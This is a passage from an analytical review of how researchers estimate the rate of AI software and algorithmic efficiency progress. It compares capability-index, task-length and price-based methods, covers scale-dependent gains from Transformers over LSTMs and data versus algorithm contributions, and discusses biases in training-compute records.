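Loss on a fixed text is a narrow measure of capability. Benchmarks for reasoning or coding are closer to what forecasters care about, but leading models often master them within a year or two, too quickly to show a long-term trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Its method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date.

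The method resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The score approaches 100% as capability rises above difficulty and 0% as it falls below. The slope determines how sharply scores rise with capability. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, as long as scores from other models link the two models' benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They did not use release dates or training compute at this stage, so the index does not depend on any assumption about how either affects capability.

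To get from the index to software progress, they used a second equation:

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from a given proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within a family, Meta used the same algorithms and data and varied the compute, so differences in capability should reflect compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, leaving out those known to be distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. These values imply software progress of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

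This result is very sensitive to k, which the researchers estimated from only twelve models. If b rises by 0.3 a year, a k of 0.20 gives 4.5× a year and a k of 0.12 gives 12×, because with a lower k, compute explains less of the improvement and software explains more. Used one at a time, the three families give 4×, 5× and 20× a year, and their 95% intervals together run from 1× to 50×.

The same paper includes three other calculations from the index:

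- Estimating k from all the models with compute figures, instead of from the three families, gives 2.7× a year (95% interval 1.1× to 6.5×). Ho and colleagues expect this to be too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, and this version of k credits compute with some of the gains from software.
- An ordinary least-squares regression of capability on compute and release date gives 20× (95% interval 7× to 40×). It has trouble separating the two causes, since compute and software improved together.
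- Scher's method, applied to ten narrow bands of capability, gives rates from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. Ho and colleagues consider this approach less reliable than their main one. Scher disagrees, because it draws on more models than the twelve behind k.

The two regressions use the same index, but their 95% intervals do not overlap. Each interval accounts for random variation within one method but not for uncertainty about which method is right.

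On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI announced that it had moved the index to a Bayesian model, which calculates a range of plausible capabilities for each AI model rather than a single best-fitting value. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* page, the published score is the mean of that range and comes with a 90% interval. The Bayesian model also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two scores have no interval and every other interval is relative to them.

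The change gives a better idea of the error in C, but it does not help with k or the compute figures, which are the larger problem for estimates of software progress. The index still reduces each model to one number, although *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an independent rebuild, found four separate dimensions of capability, including scientific knowledge and the ability to carry out tasks as an agent. A high score also does not guarantee good work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's tasks, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met its standard for employees.

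### Working back from the length of tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the software tasks a model can complete. A model's time horizon is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Between 2019 and 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used this trend to work out the growth of software efficiency. They assumed that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, which gives

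growth of time horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + growth of software efficiency)

where ε is the percentage increase in the time horizon from a 1% increase in effective compute. Rearranged, the equation becomes

growth of software efficiency = (growth of time horizon / ε) − growth of training compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimated ε at about 0.454 by comparing larger and smaller models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A seven-month doubling time is a continuous growth rate of 1.19 a year, and dividing that by 0.454 gives a growth rate of 2.62 for effective compute. Subtracting their software estimate of 1.265 leaves roughly 1.35 for training compute, or growth of 3.9× a year.

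The software figure is a continuous rate, so the yearly multiple is e^1.265, or about 3.5×. The rate's 95% interval is 0.667 to 3.614, equivalent to 1.9× to 37× a year.

The calculation magnifies errors in ε, because it divides by ε and then subtracts a large number. If the true value of ε were 20% lower, software progress would be 6.8× a year instead of 3.5×, and if it were 20% higher, progress would be 2.3×. Whitfill and colleagues warn that two model families may not represent other models. They also inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from other benchmarks, and measured the Llama models less carefully than METR normally does.

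This method has the advantage that METR's tasks resemble paid work more closely than text prediction does, and success at them reflects post-training as well as pre-training. The estimate also does not depend on the paper's most disputed assumption, that the supply of compute for experiments is the only thing that limits software research. Whitfill and colleagues need this assumption for their forecasts.

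### Using the falling price of a fixed score

The last method uses prices instead of training compute. If users pay less each year for the same performance, and cheaper chips explain only part of the fall, better software may explain the rest. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected prices from archived copies of the Artificial Analysis website dating back to April 2024. They multiplied these by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. This gave the price of running a whole benchmark, which accounts for reasoning models that are cheap per token but use many tokens.

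They then estimated how fast this price fell for a given score, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on a mock mathematics competition.

Because part of the fall in prices could come from companies cutting their profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so competition should keep their prices close to costs. Their prices fell 4.6× a year on the science questions and 4.7× on the mathematics. The researchers then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, assuming that hardware costs fall by 30% a year. This left annual falls of 3.2× for science (90% interval 1.5× to 6.8×) and 3.3× for mathematics (1.4× to 7.9×). Using Epoch AI's figure of 49% annual growth in chip performance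 per dollar since 2023 instead would change little, giving about 3.1× for both.

The choice of models matters more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, rather than only those offering the best value, the adjusted figure for the science questions dropped to 0.85×, which would mean efficiency got slightly worse. They suggest that many developers are prioritizing something other than a low price on these benchmarks, such as speed.

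This method measures the efficiency of running models, which can improve without any gain in training efficiency. For instance, a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run, but it may take just as much to train. So the estimate of 3× is useful evidence about software in general, but it can't replace the training figure in the formula for effective compute.

### The results side by side

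| Method | Source | Period | Stages covered | Central value per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least compute for a fixed score | Scher | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted) | 2×–200× (80%, around an overall guess of 20×) |
| Scaling law with time trend | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Pre-training | 2.8× | 1.5×–64× (90%) |
| Capability index, main fit | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 1×–50× (across three model families) |
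| Capability index, slope from all models | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | 2.7× | 1.1×–6.5× (95%) |
| Capability index, least squares | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | 20× | 7×–40× (95%) |
| Capability index, direct observation | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | 10× (median) | 2×–400× (range of results) |
| Length of tasks | Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3.5× | 1.9×–37× (95%) |
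| Price of a fixed score | Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | None (cost of running models) | 3.2× | 1.5×–6.8× (90%) |

The compute figures cover mostly pre-training, but the scores also include the benefits of post-training. This can make software progress look faster than it is. If a developer uses a lot of compute for post-training, the model gets better, and the extra capability counts as a gain in efficiency.

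In a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter post, Anson Ho, the first author of both the scaling-law paper and the index paper, gave an overall best guess that software efficiency rises about 10× a year once all training compute is included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This is a personal judgement, not the output of a model, and Ho suggests it could easily change.

Ho's guess is higher than most of the central values in the table, largely because Ho thinks those values miss some of the gains from post-training. There is little evidence on the size of these gains. Ho and a colleague had earlier found that the first reasoning models gave an improvement equivalent to a roughly tenfold reduction in compute on some science and mathematics benchmarks, but a single jump does not establish a yearly rate. The AI company Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3× a year for post-training, without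 explaining it. Multiplying that by 3× for pre-training would give 9×, close to Ho's guess, but Ho does not rely on Anthropic's figure.

Epoch AI lists its work on the subject on its *AI software progress* page, and nothing there supersedes Ho's estimate. The four items it added between April and September 2026 deal with other questions, such as whether Chinese developers can keep up and how well large numbers of automated researchers could divide up their work.

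### How independent are the estimates?

Several of the figures are close. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three of them: the scaling-law study's halving time of eight months, a guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the 3× a year from falling prices. All three imply a halving time of six to eight months. But the scaling-law study measured text prediction up to 2023, and the price study measured the cost of running models after that. Training and running efficiency can improve at different rates, so the match between the two studies could be a coincidence.

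Some of the other estimates share data. Those by Scher, by Ho and colleagues (2025), and by Whitfill and colleagues all use training compute figures from Epoch AI's database, so a systematic error there would affect all three. The last two also rely on the Llama 3.1 family to work out how much compute contributes to capability. The price study used no training compute data, but it took its scores from Epoch AI and its prices from Artificial Analysis, which also supplied Scher's scores.

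The scaling-law fit, the main index calculation and the task-length calculation also share the assumption that better software saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. The scaling-law study further assumes that every developer has equally good software on a given date, which Ho now calls clearly false. If these assumptions are wrong, the estimates may agree only because they contain similar errors.

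The agreement also depends on the choice of years. Whitfill and colleagues noted that their 3.5× estimate closely matched the scaling-law estimate, but they used METR's trend since 2019. That trend may have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every four months. With the same ε and growth in training compute, the faster trend would imply software progress of about 25× a year. That would be far above the scaling-law estimate, but close to the least-squares result from the capability index and to Scher's overall guess.

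One explanation is that software progress has accelerated, which Ho considers possible. The two training studies that cover years before 2020 give about 3× a year, while most calculations limited to 2023–2025 give 6× or more. But the recent figures also include gains from distillation and from models that reason at length, and they leave out much of the compute that went into both. Without better records of that compute, it is hard to tell a real acceleration from a change in what the estimates measure.

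Rapid progress still has some independent support. The scaling-law study used loss figures that researchers had published over more than a decade, and these overlap very little with the benchmark scores and compute estimates behind the recent studies. Both sets of data suggest a rate well above the 1.3× a year that Davidson used after halving the ImageNet figure, but they do not establish whether it is nearer 3× or 20×.

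## Does software efficiency have a single value?

Several of the estimates above treat software efficiency as a single multiplier for training runs of every size. But if an innovation saves a larger share of compute in large runs, as in Davidson's toy example, its value depends on how much compute developers use. Measured software efficiency can then rise as developers use more compute, even in a year when nobody improves the software.

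In their work on the capability index, Ho and colleagues suggested that compute requirements might be falling faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they had too little data to test the idea and assumed a single rate. Researchers can get better evidence by training old and new kinds of model at several sizes than by relying on records of existing models.

### Innovations that change the slope

For a given kind of model, loss falls with training compute roughly as follows:

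loss = E + B / compute^s

E is the error no model can avoid, B sets the height of the curve, and the scaling exponent s determines how quickly loss falls as compute grows.

If new software lowers B and leaves s unchanged, it reduces the compute needed to reach any given loss by the same factor at every scale, so a single multiplier fully describes the innovation. Muon, a recent method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, seems to have this effect. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that Muon makes training about 40% more efficient across scales.

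If new software raises s, the gain grows with compute. Setting the old and new losses equal gives

gain = constant × compute^(s_new / s_old − 1)

where compute is the amount used with the new software. If the exponent in this formula is 0.4, for example, a training run ten times as large has a gain 2.5 times as large.

The gain can also shrink with scale. Developers usually filter low-quality pages out of web text before training. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compares filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text. Unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough, because filtering leaves less to learn from and large models can extract something useful even from poor text. For a collection of 240 trillion tokens, the paper estimates that unfiltered text might overtake a standard filter at around 10^30 FLOP. No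 developer has used nearly that much compute, so filtering still helps, but a multiplier measured on small models would overstate the value of filtering for large ones.

### Experiments with old and new models

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the price study, reports the most detailed experiments on scale. The team looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain implied by the scaling-law study of language models.

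The first experiments were ablations on a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. Each experiment replaced one component with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Component | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer, which adjusts the parameters during training | AdamW instead of SGD | 1.9× |
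| Normalization, which keeps signals in the network at a stable size | Before each layer instead of after it | 1.9× |
| Position encoding, which marks the order of words | Rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.4× |
| Activation function, which shapes the output of each unit | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.2× |
| Learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of each adjustment | Newer instead of older schedules | Under 1.05× |

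These gains do not multiply as forecasters usually assume. When the researchers restored the older versions of everything except the optimizer, the model needed only 1.3 times as much compute, rather than the 3.4 times predicted from the separate results. They suggest that the parts of each design suit one another, so a single old part does more harm in a new model than it did in the old one. Multiplying a list of published gains would therefore overstate progress.

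A bigger change began in 2017, when Transformers started to replace LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time. In training runs of about 10^15 FLOP, switching from an LSTM to a modern Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3. Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scales, even after adding estimates from other studies for innovations they had not tested.

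They then trained both types of network at a range of sizes, using about 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP for the Transformers and less than 10^17 for the LSTMs. The scaling exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage rose from 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP to 26× at 3×10^16. A Transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, so the later improvements had little effect on the exponent.

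The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers divided compute between larger models and more data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, a rule now named after their model Chinchilla. The two rules give similar results in medium-sized runs but diverge in large ones. Under Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the gain from the correction is about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP and 7× at 10^23.

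Together, the changes account for a 6,930× gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or 2.23× a year. This is about a third of the 22,000× gain to be explained. The two scale-dependent changes contribute a factor of 2,700, which is 89% of the 6,930× gain on a logarithmic scale, and all the others together contribute a factor of only 2.6.

### Extrapolating to large training runs

Nobody has trained an LSTM with 10^23 FLOP, so the large gains come from extending the curves far beyond the experiments. A power law through the two measured gains, 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3×10^16, has an exponent of ln(26/6.3) / ln(30), or about 0.42. Extending it from 10^15 to 10^23 FLOP multiplies the 6.3× gain by 10^(8 × 0.42), which gives roughly 14,000×.

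Over that distance, lowering or raising the exponent by 0.1 changes the answer more than sixfold, to about 2,300× or 91,000×. The fitted scaling exponents imply a value of 0.093/0.067 − 1, or 0.39, which gives about 8,000×. Two reasonable readings of the same experiment therefore differ by a factor of almost two.

Gundlach and colleagues made a similar check in a revised version of the paper. Starting from a total of 3,360× for 2023, they varied the difference between the two scaling exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The starting total is also unsettled, since their 2026 conference abstract gives 6,930×, about twice as much.

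Tuning is a bigger concern than statistical error in the fitted exponents, which is at most 0.001. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and had little reason to do the same for LSTMs. When Gundlach and colleagues removed dropout, a technique that switches off parts of a network at random during training, the loss of one LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. Further improvements of this kind might raise the LSTM's exponent and shrink the gap. But the experiments may also understate the Transformer's advantage, because the models read only 128 tokens at a time and Transformers are particularly good at using long passages.

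Other evidence suggests that software can change the slope, though by less. Chen and colleagues trained Transformers that gained extra layers during training. Compared with a standard Transformer, this reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2×10^21, and the researchers project a factor of 2.7 at 10^25. They tested the forecast with a run eight times larger than any used to fit the curve, and its loss matched the prediction. But this gain grows by only about 12% for each tenfold increase in compute, while the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grows by a factor of about 2.5. Chen and colleagues also note that innovations with constant gains are more common.

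Some gains that look constant may vary with scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted a 2× gain at every scale for mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, points to two studies in which this gain grows with compute. They disagree about its size, since one puts it at 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20× at 10^20 FLOP. The evidence that scale matters is much stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of its effect.

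### The choice of baseline

Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, each time with 4.2 times as much compute as the year before, which is roughly how fast the compute used for notable models has grown. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the developer's software efficiency would rise by 63% a year if measured against an LSTM, but would stay constant at 2× if measured against an ordinary Transformer. They call this effect of the chosen baseline "reference dependence".

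Both rates are correct. Converting a run into its LSTM equivalent gives a larger number each year, but each extra unit of LSTM compute adds less capability, because LSTMs gain less from scale. A forecaster makes an error by combining the growth rate from one baseline with the relationship between compute and capability from another.

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this effect explains most of the eight-month halving time in the scaling-law study. If Transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows with scale, a method that attributes the extra advantage to software would find progress after 2018 even if nobody had changed the algorithms. One reader objected that the study includes many models from after 2018, trained with different amounts of compute. If later models did no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should find no progress.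 The objection is right in principle, but the study's data separate the effects of compute and time poorly.

The amount of compute matters as much as the baseline software. Forethought compares two versions of Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for 2017 to 2025:

| Compute | Total gain over LSTMs | Doubling time | Continuous growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing as it did historically | 21,400× | About 7 months | 125% |
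| Fixed at 10^18 FLOP | 155× | About 13 months | 63% |

Most of the gain at fixed compute comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. A forecaster who expects no comparable switch would have to use a much lower rate of software progress.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a programming competition, provides a check on progress at small scales. Contestants train a language model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss, on fixed data, as quickly as possible. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), a follow-up to the Gundlach study, uses the speedrun records to estimate a gain of 1.6× a year between 2019 and 2026. The 155× gain in the experiments also works out to 1.6× a year if it covers 2012 to 2023, but to 1.9× a year if it covers Forethought's period of 2017 to 2025.

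The match is weaker for 2019 to 2023, the years both sources cover. The experiments predict a total gain of 2.9×, while the speedrun implies 6.8×. Gundlach and colleagues may have missed some innovations, and contestants may have found tricks that work only for models of this size, such as particular learning-rate settings. Such tricks raise the measured gain without helping developers who train larger models.

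### Better data or better algorithms?

The experiments with LSTMs and Transformers kept the training text the same, but developers have also improved their data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data explains a large part of recent software progress. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares training on such data to coaching a child for an exam, which improves the child's performance on the exam and similar work without changing the child's aptitude.

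Millidge offered little quantitative evidence but proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change helps more. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a similar experiment. It trained combinations of public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. On a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

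Here too, the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains. Together, the newest data and design improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give 44×. The researchers describe the two effects as mostly independent because their sum explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the compute savings can still depend on each other, since the same rise in score can correspond to very different amounts of compute.

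The balance might differ for large models. Small models can store less, so they benefit more from carefully chosen text, as Mohri and colleagues also found. Many design improvements mainly prevent large training runs from failing or running out of memory, a benefit that a small experiment cannot show. The team also left out synthetic data and material written by experts, two of the changes Millidge considers most important.

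Better data is also hard to separate from better use of data. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* examines attempts to reproduce GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. With newer text, developers matched its score on one benchmark using between a third and a tenth as many tokens. But OpenAI had probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, which wastes compute. The paper's estimate of the gain from data quality alone, which allows for this repetition, is about 2× to 4×.

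Millidge's explanation and Gundlach and colleagues' experiments concern different measures of progress. The 22,000× and 6,930× gains are both based on loss, and training on exam-like questions may do little to improve a model's prediction of ordinary text. In an online discussion of *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a co-author of the Gundlach study said the team does not claim that better data explains the difference between the two figures. Scale-dependent algorithms could therefore explain much of the fall in loss up to 2023, and better data much of the later rise in benchmark scores.

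### What "algorithmic progress" includes

Byrnes, who disclaims expertise in training language models, divides the changes into five categories:

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's view of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Transformers, optimizers, mixture of experts | A large gain from Transformers, then probably less than 10× since 2018 |
| Longer context | Methods that let a model consider more text at once | Important, but hard to quantify |
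| Adaptation to hardware | Faster code, lower-precision numbers | Sometimes large, but with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert, synthetic and filtered data | Important, but of unknown size |
| Changes in what models do | Learning from human feedback, long reasoning, images | Not really a gain in efficiency |

The categories behave differently over time. Better code can raise the share of a chip's theoretical speed that developers achieve, but never above 100%, so it cannot produce exponential growth for long. Gains from better code can also be counted twice. In an example from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a company adds chips and its utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, because the chips spend more time waiting for each other. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. If the company counts this as a 1.5× software gain, while an analyst counts the new chips at 60% utilisation, the same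 improvement is counted as both software and hardware progress.

The last category is the most disputed. One reader pointed out that training models to reason counts as an efficiency gain, since a small model with this training can match a larger one without it. Ho's tenfold figure for the first reasoning models uses this approach. But the size of the gain depends on the task, and no multiplier exists for tasks that an older model could not do with any amount of compute.

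OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and a developer can now match its performance on a set of benchmarks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes also tried to account for this fall, suggesting a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for adaptation to hardware and 8 for better data. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they are weak evidence about any one category, but they show that a large fall in cost is possible without a large gain from algorithms alone.

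### How much of software growth comes from compute?

In Epoch AI's February newsletter post, Anson Ho partly accepts both explanations. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, have fairly similar designs. Yet at Ho's best guess of 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Ho finds it hard to believe that new algorithms alone produced a gain that large, and thinks that better data and scale-dependent innovations both played important roles.

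Ho has several reservations about the Gundlach study, however. It relies on a "heroic" extrapolation over five orders of magnitude, and gains that depend on scale in small runs might behave differently in large ones. Its total estimate of 2.23× a year is also far below Ho's own. Part of the difference could arise because the study leaves out post-training, or because it uses a trend in which leading models reach only about 10^23 FLOP by 2025. The largest models used much more compute, and their gains measured against the LSTM baseline would be greater.

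If the Gundlach study is roughly right, part of the measured growth in software efficiency comes from spending on compute. A developer who buys more chips gets more from the Transformer without discovering anything new, but an analyst who measures software against an old baseline counts the gain as research output. In Forethought's comparison, about half of the continuous growth since 2017 disappears when compute is fixed. A forecaster who credits researchers with all of that growth would overestimate how much progress they would make if compute stopped growing.

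Holding compute fixed does not entirely remove its influence. Forethought argues that larger compute budgets also make scale-dependent innovations easier to find. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would beat a carefully tuned LSTM, so researchers would probably have noticed its advantage without the skill and persistence that small experiments require. Growth in compute may therefore have sped up some discoveries that are now measured as software progress at every scale.

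Spending on compute cannot explain all of the progress, because capabilities improved in 2025 with little growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data explains those gains more easily. Counts of researchers leave out spending on data. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for their models, and Millidge estimated that two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion. If this spending produced much of the recent progress, analysts need to include it as an input to software research.

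## How do gaps and biases in the records of AI models distort the estimates?

Observational estimates of software progress rely on incomplete records. Training compute figures are often guesses, and benchmark scores measure capability imperfectly. These faults widen the intervals around the estimates, and many also bias the central value.

| Fault in the records | Effect on estimated software progress |
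|---|---|
| In a given year, developers with better software use more compute | Too low |
| In a given year, developers with better software use less compute | Too high |
| Analysts have no compute figures for some models and guess others | Either direction, though random errors often raise it |
| Compute figures leave out post-training | Too high |
| Scores leave out the gains from post-training | Too low |
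| Compute figures leave out the larger model that a smaller one learned from | Too high |
| An inefficient model is the first to reach a score | Too high |
| Developers increasingly train small models for longer, to make them cheaper to run | Too low |
| Leading models approach the maximum score | Too low |
| Developers train for the benchmark, or its questions leak into training data | Too high |

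### Do developers with better software use more compute or less?

Several of the methods described earlier fit a regression, which in simplified form is

score = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + g × year

b is the number of points gained from a tenfold increase in compute, and g is the number gained each year at fixed compute. Software progress is g/b, measured in powers of ten per year. The estimate of b comes from comparing models that were released in the same year but used different amounts of compute. Any improvement between years that extra compute does not explain counts towards g.

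This works if all developers have equally good software in a given year, or if the quality of their software is unrelated to how much compute they use. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how the estimates can be biased when neither condition holds.

In an invented case, one developer has ten times the compute of another. Scores rise by 10 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Between 2024 and 2025, both developers increase their compute tenfold, and their software becomes 3.2 times as efficient, which adds 5 points to their scores. The columns differ only in which developer has the better software.

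| | Compute (FLOP) | Equal software | Large developer better | Small developer better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer, 2024 | 10^23 | 20 | 18 | 22 |
| Large developer, 2024 | 10^24 | 30 | 32 | 28 |
| Small developer, 2025 | 10^24 | 35 | 33 | 37 |
| Large developer, 2025 | 10^25 | 45 | 47 | 43 |
| Estimated b | | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| Estimated g | | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Estimated software progress | | 3.2× | 1.2× | 32× |

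When the large developer has better software, it leads by 14 points, and the regression attributes all 14 to compute. Average scores rise by 15 points between the two years, which leaves only 1 point for software. When the small developer has better software, compute appears to add only 6 points, leaving 9 for software. The true rate is 3.2× a year in every column.

To gauge the possible error, Whitfill ran a simulation with the actual dataset sizes and dates from the scaling-law study of language models. Whitfill assumed that models' data efficiency grew by 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between software quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much software differs between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

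The direction of the bias is hard to know. Companies with the most data may also have the best engineers, which would make the estimates too low. But a company with better software may choose not to pay for an enormous training run because it can release a leading model without one, which would make the estimates too high.

Whitfill gives one piece of evidence that the scaling-law estimate is too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the algorithms fixed give an exponent of about 0.37 for the effect of data on loss, while the scaling-law study estimated about 0.04. The study divides by this exponent to calculate the rate of software progress, so it could have overstated the growth rate by a factor of about nine. If that applied to its whole estimate, 2.8× a year would fall to about 1.12×. In an Epoch AI newsletter post, Anson Ho, the study's first author, called this criticism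 potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

But selection probably does not explain the whole gap. Whitfill's formula implies that a developer with ten times as much data as another would have to use it nearly eight times less efficiently. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass. Ho and colleagues attributed the low exponent to the size of the models in their data.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It uses a regression on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The regression includes a separate term for each major developer, which removes the bias from lasting differences between companies and also shows how large those differences are. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as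 developers of small models, and Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently.

All ten major developers were more efficient than the developers of small models, which suggests that developers with more compute tend to have better software. But Mertens and colleagues also found weak, statistically insignificant evidence that companies with larger models were less efficient. The direction of the bias may therefore depend on which developers a dataset includes. Efficiency also varies within companies. Even after allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Including a term for each company cannot correct for this variation.

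The same regression gives very different results for different groups of models. The coefficients that Mertens and colleagues report imply the following gains in software efficiency between the first period (late 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025):

| Models included | Points gained per tenfold compute (log-odds scale) | Software gain over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
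| All 809 | 0.79 | 7.5× |
| Ten major developers | 0.89 | 2.2× |
| Their smaller models | 1.10 | 1.7× |
| Their larger models | 0.47 | 51× |

The gains in the second and third rows are not statistically distinguishable from zero. As in the invented example, the estimate is high where the measured effect of compute is weak. Software may have improved more for large models, but this regression cannot separate such an improvement from the effect of selection.

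### Training compute that developers do not disclose

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training text, anyone can estimate its pre-training compute. The companies behind the leading closed models, which outsiders cannot download, usually publish neither. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, these companies rarely disclose which chips they have, so analysts often have to work from power capacity and spending. The resulting ranges can be wide. For Hailuo 02, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million for spending on training compute.

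A guess about one model's compute can change how much of the progress at the frontier is attributed to compute. Mertens and colleagues took figures for 16 models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes its own estimates. Their figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 10^27.6 FLOP, about 5,000 times as much as for Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period. On their log-odds scale, this increase in compute predicts a gain of 2.9, more than the actual gain of 2.5. If the GPT-4.5 figure were ten times too high, compute would predict a gain of only 2.1, and other factors would have to explain the rest. Compute remained the main driver of frontier progress when they left out all 16 models, but the sample then lacked several of the largest closed models.

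Even random errors in compute figures can bias a regression. They weaken the measured relationship between compute and scores, which lowers the estimate of b, so more of the improvement is attributed to software. In the example with equal software, errors that reduced the estimate of b from 10 to 8 would raise the estimate of software progress from 3.2× to 7.5× a year.

Random errors in compute figures also raise estimates of progress that are based on the least compute needed to reach a fixed score. A model whose compute is underestimated is more likely to set a record for least compute, while an overestimate usually has no effect unless the model was the first to reach the score. An early version of Scher's analysis gave an estimate of about 200× a year because the database had wrong entries for a couple of models.

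Models missing from the records can make estimates of compute savings too high or too low. GPT-4 is the starting point for Scher's four lowest thresholds, partly because weaker models from before 2023 had no compute figures or scores. GPT-4 used far more compute than a model needs to score 5 points, so the later savings look larger than they were. But if the first model to reach a score was a closed one with a very large training run whose compute nobody has estimated, the trend starts from a model that used less compute and understates the savings.

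### Post-training

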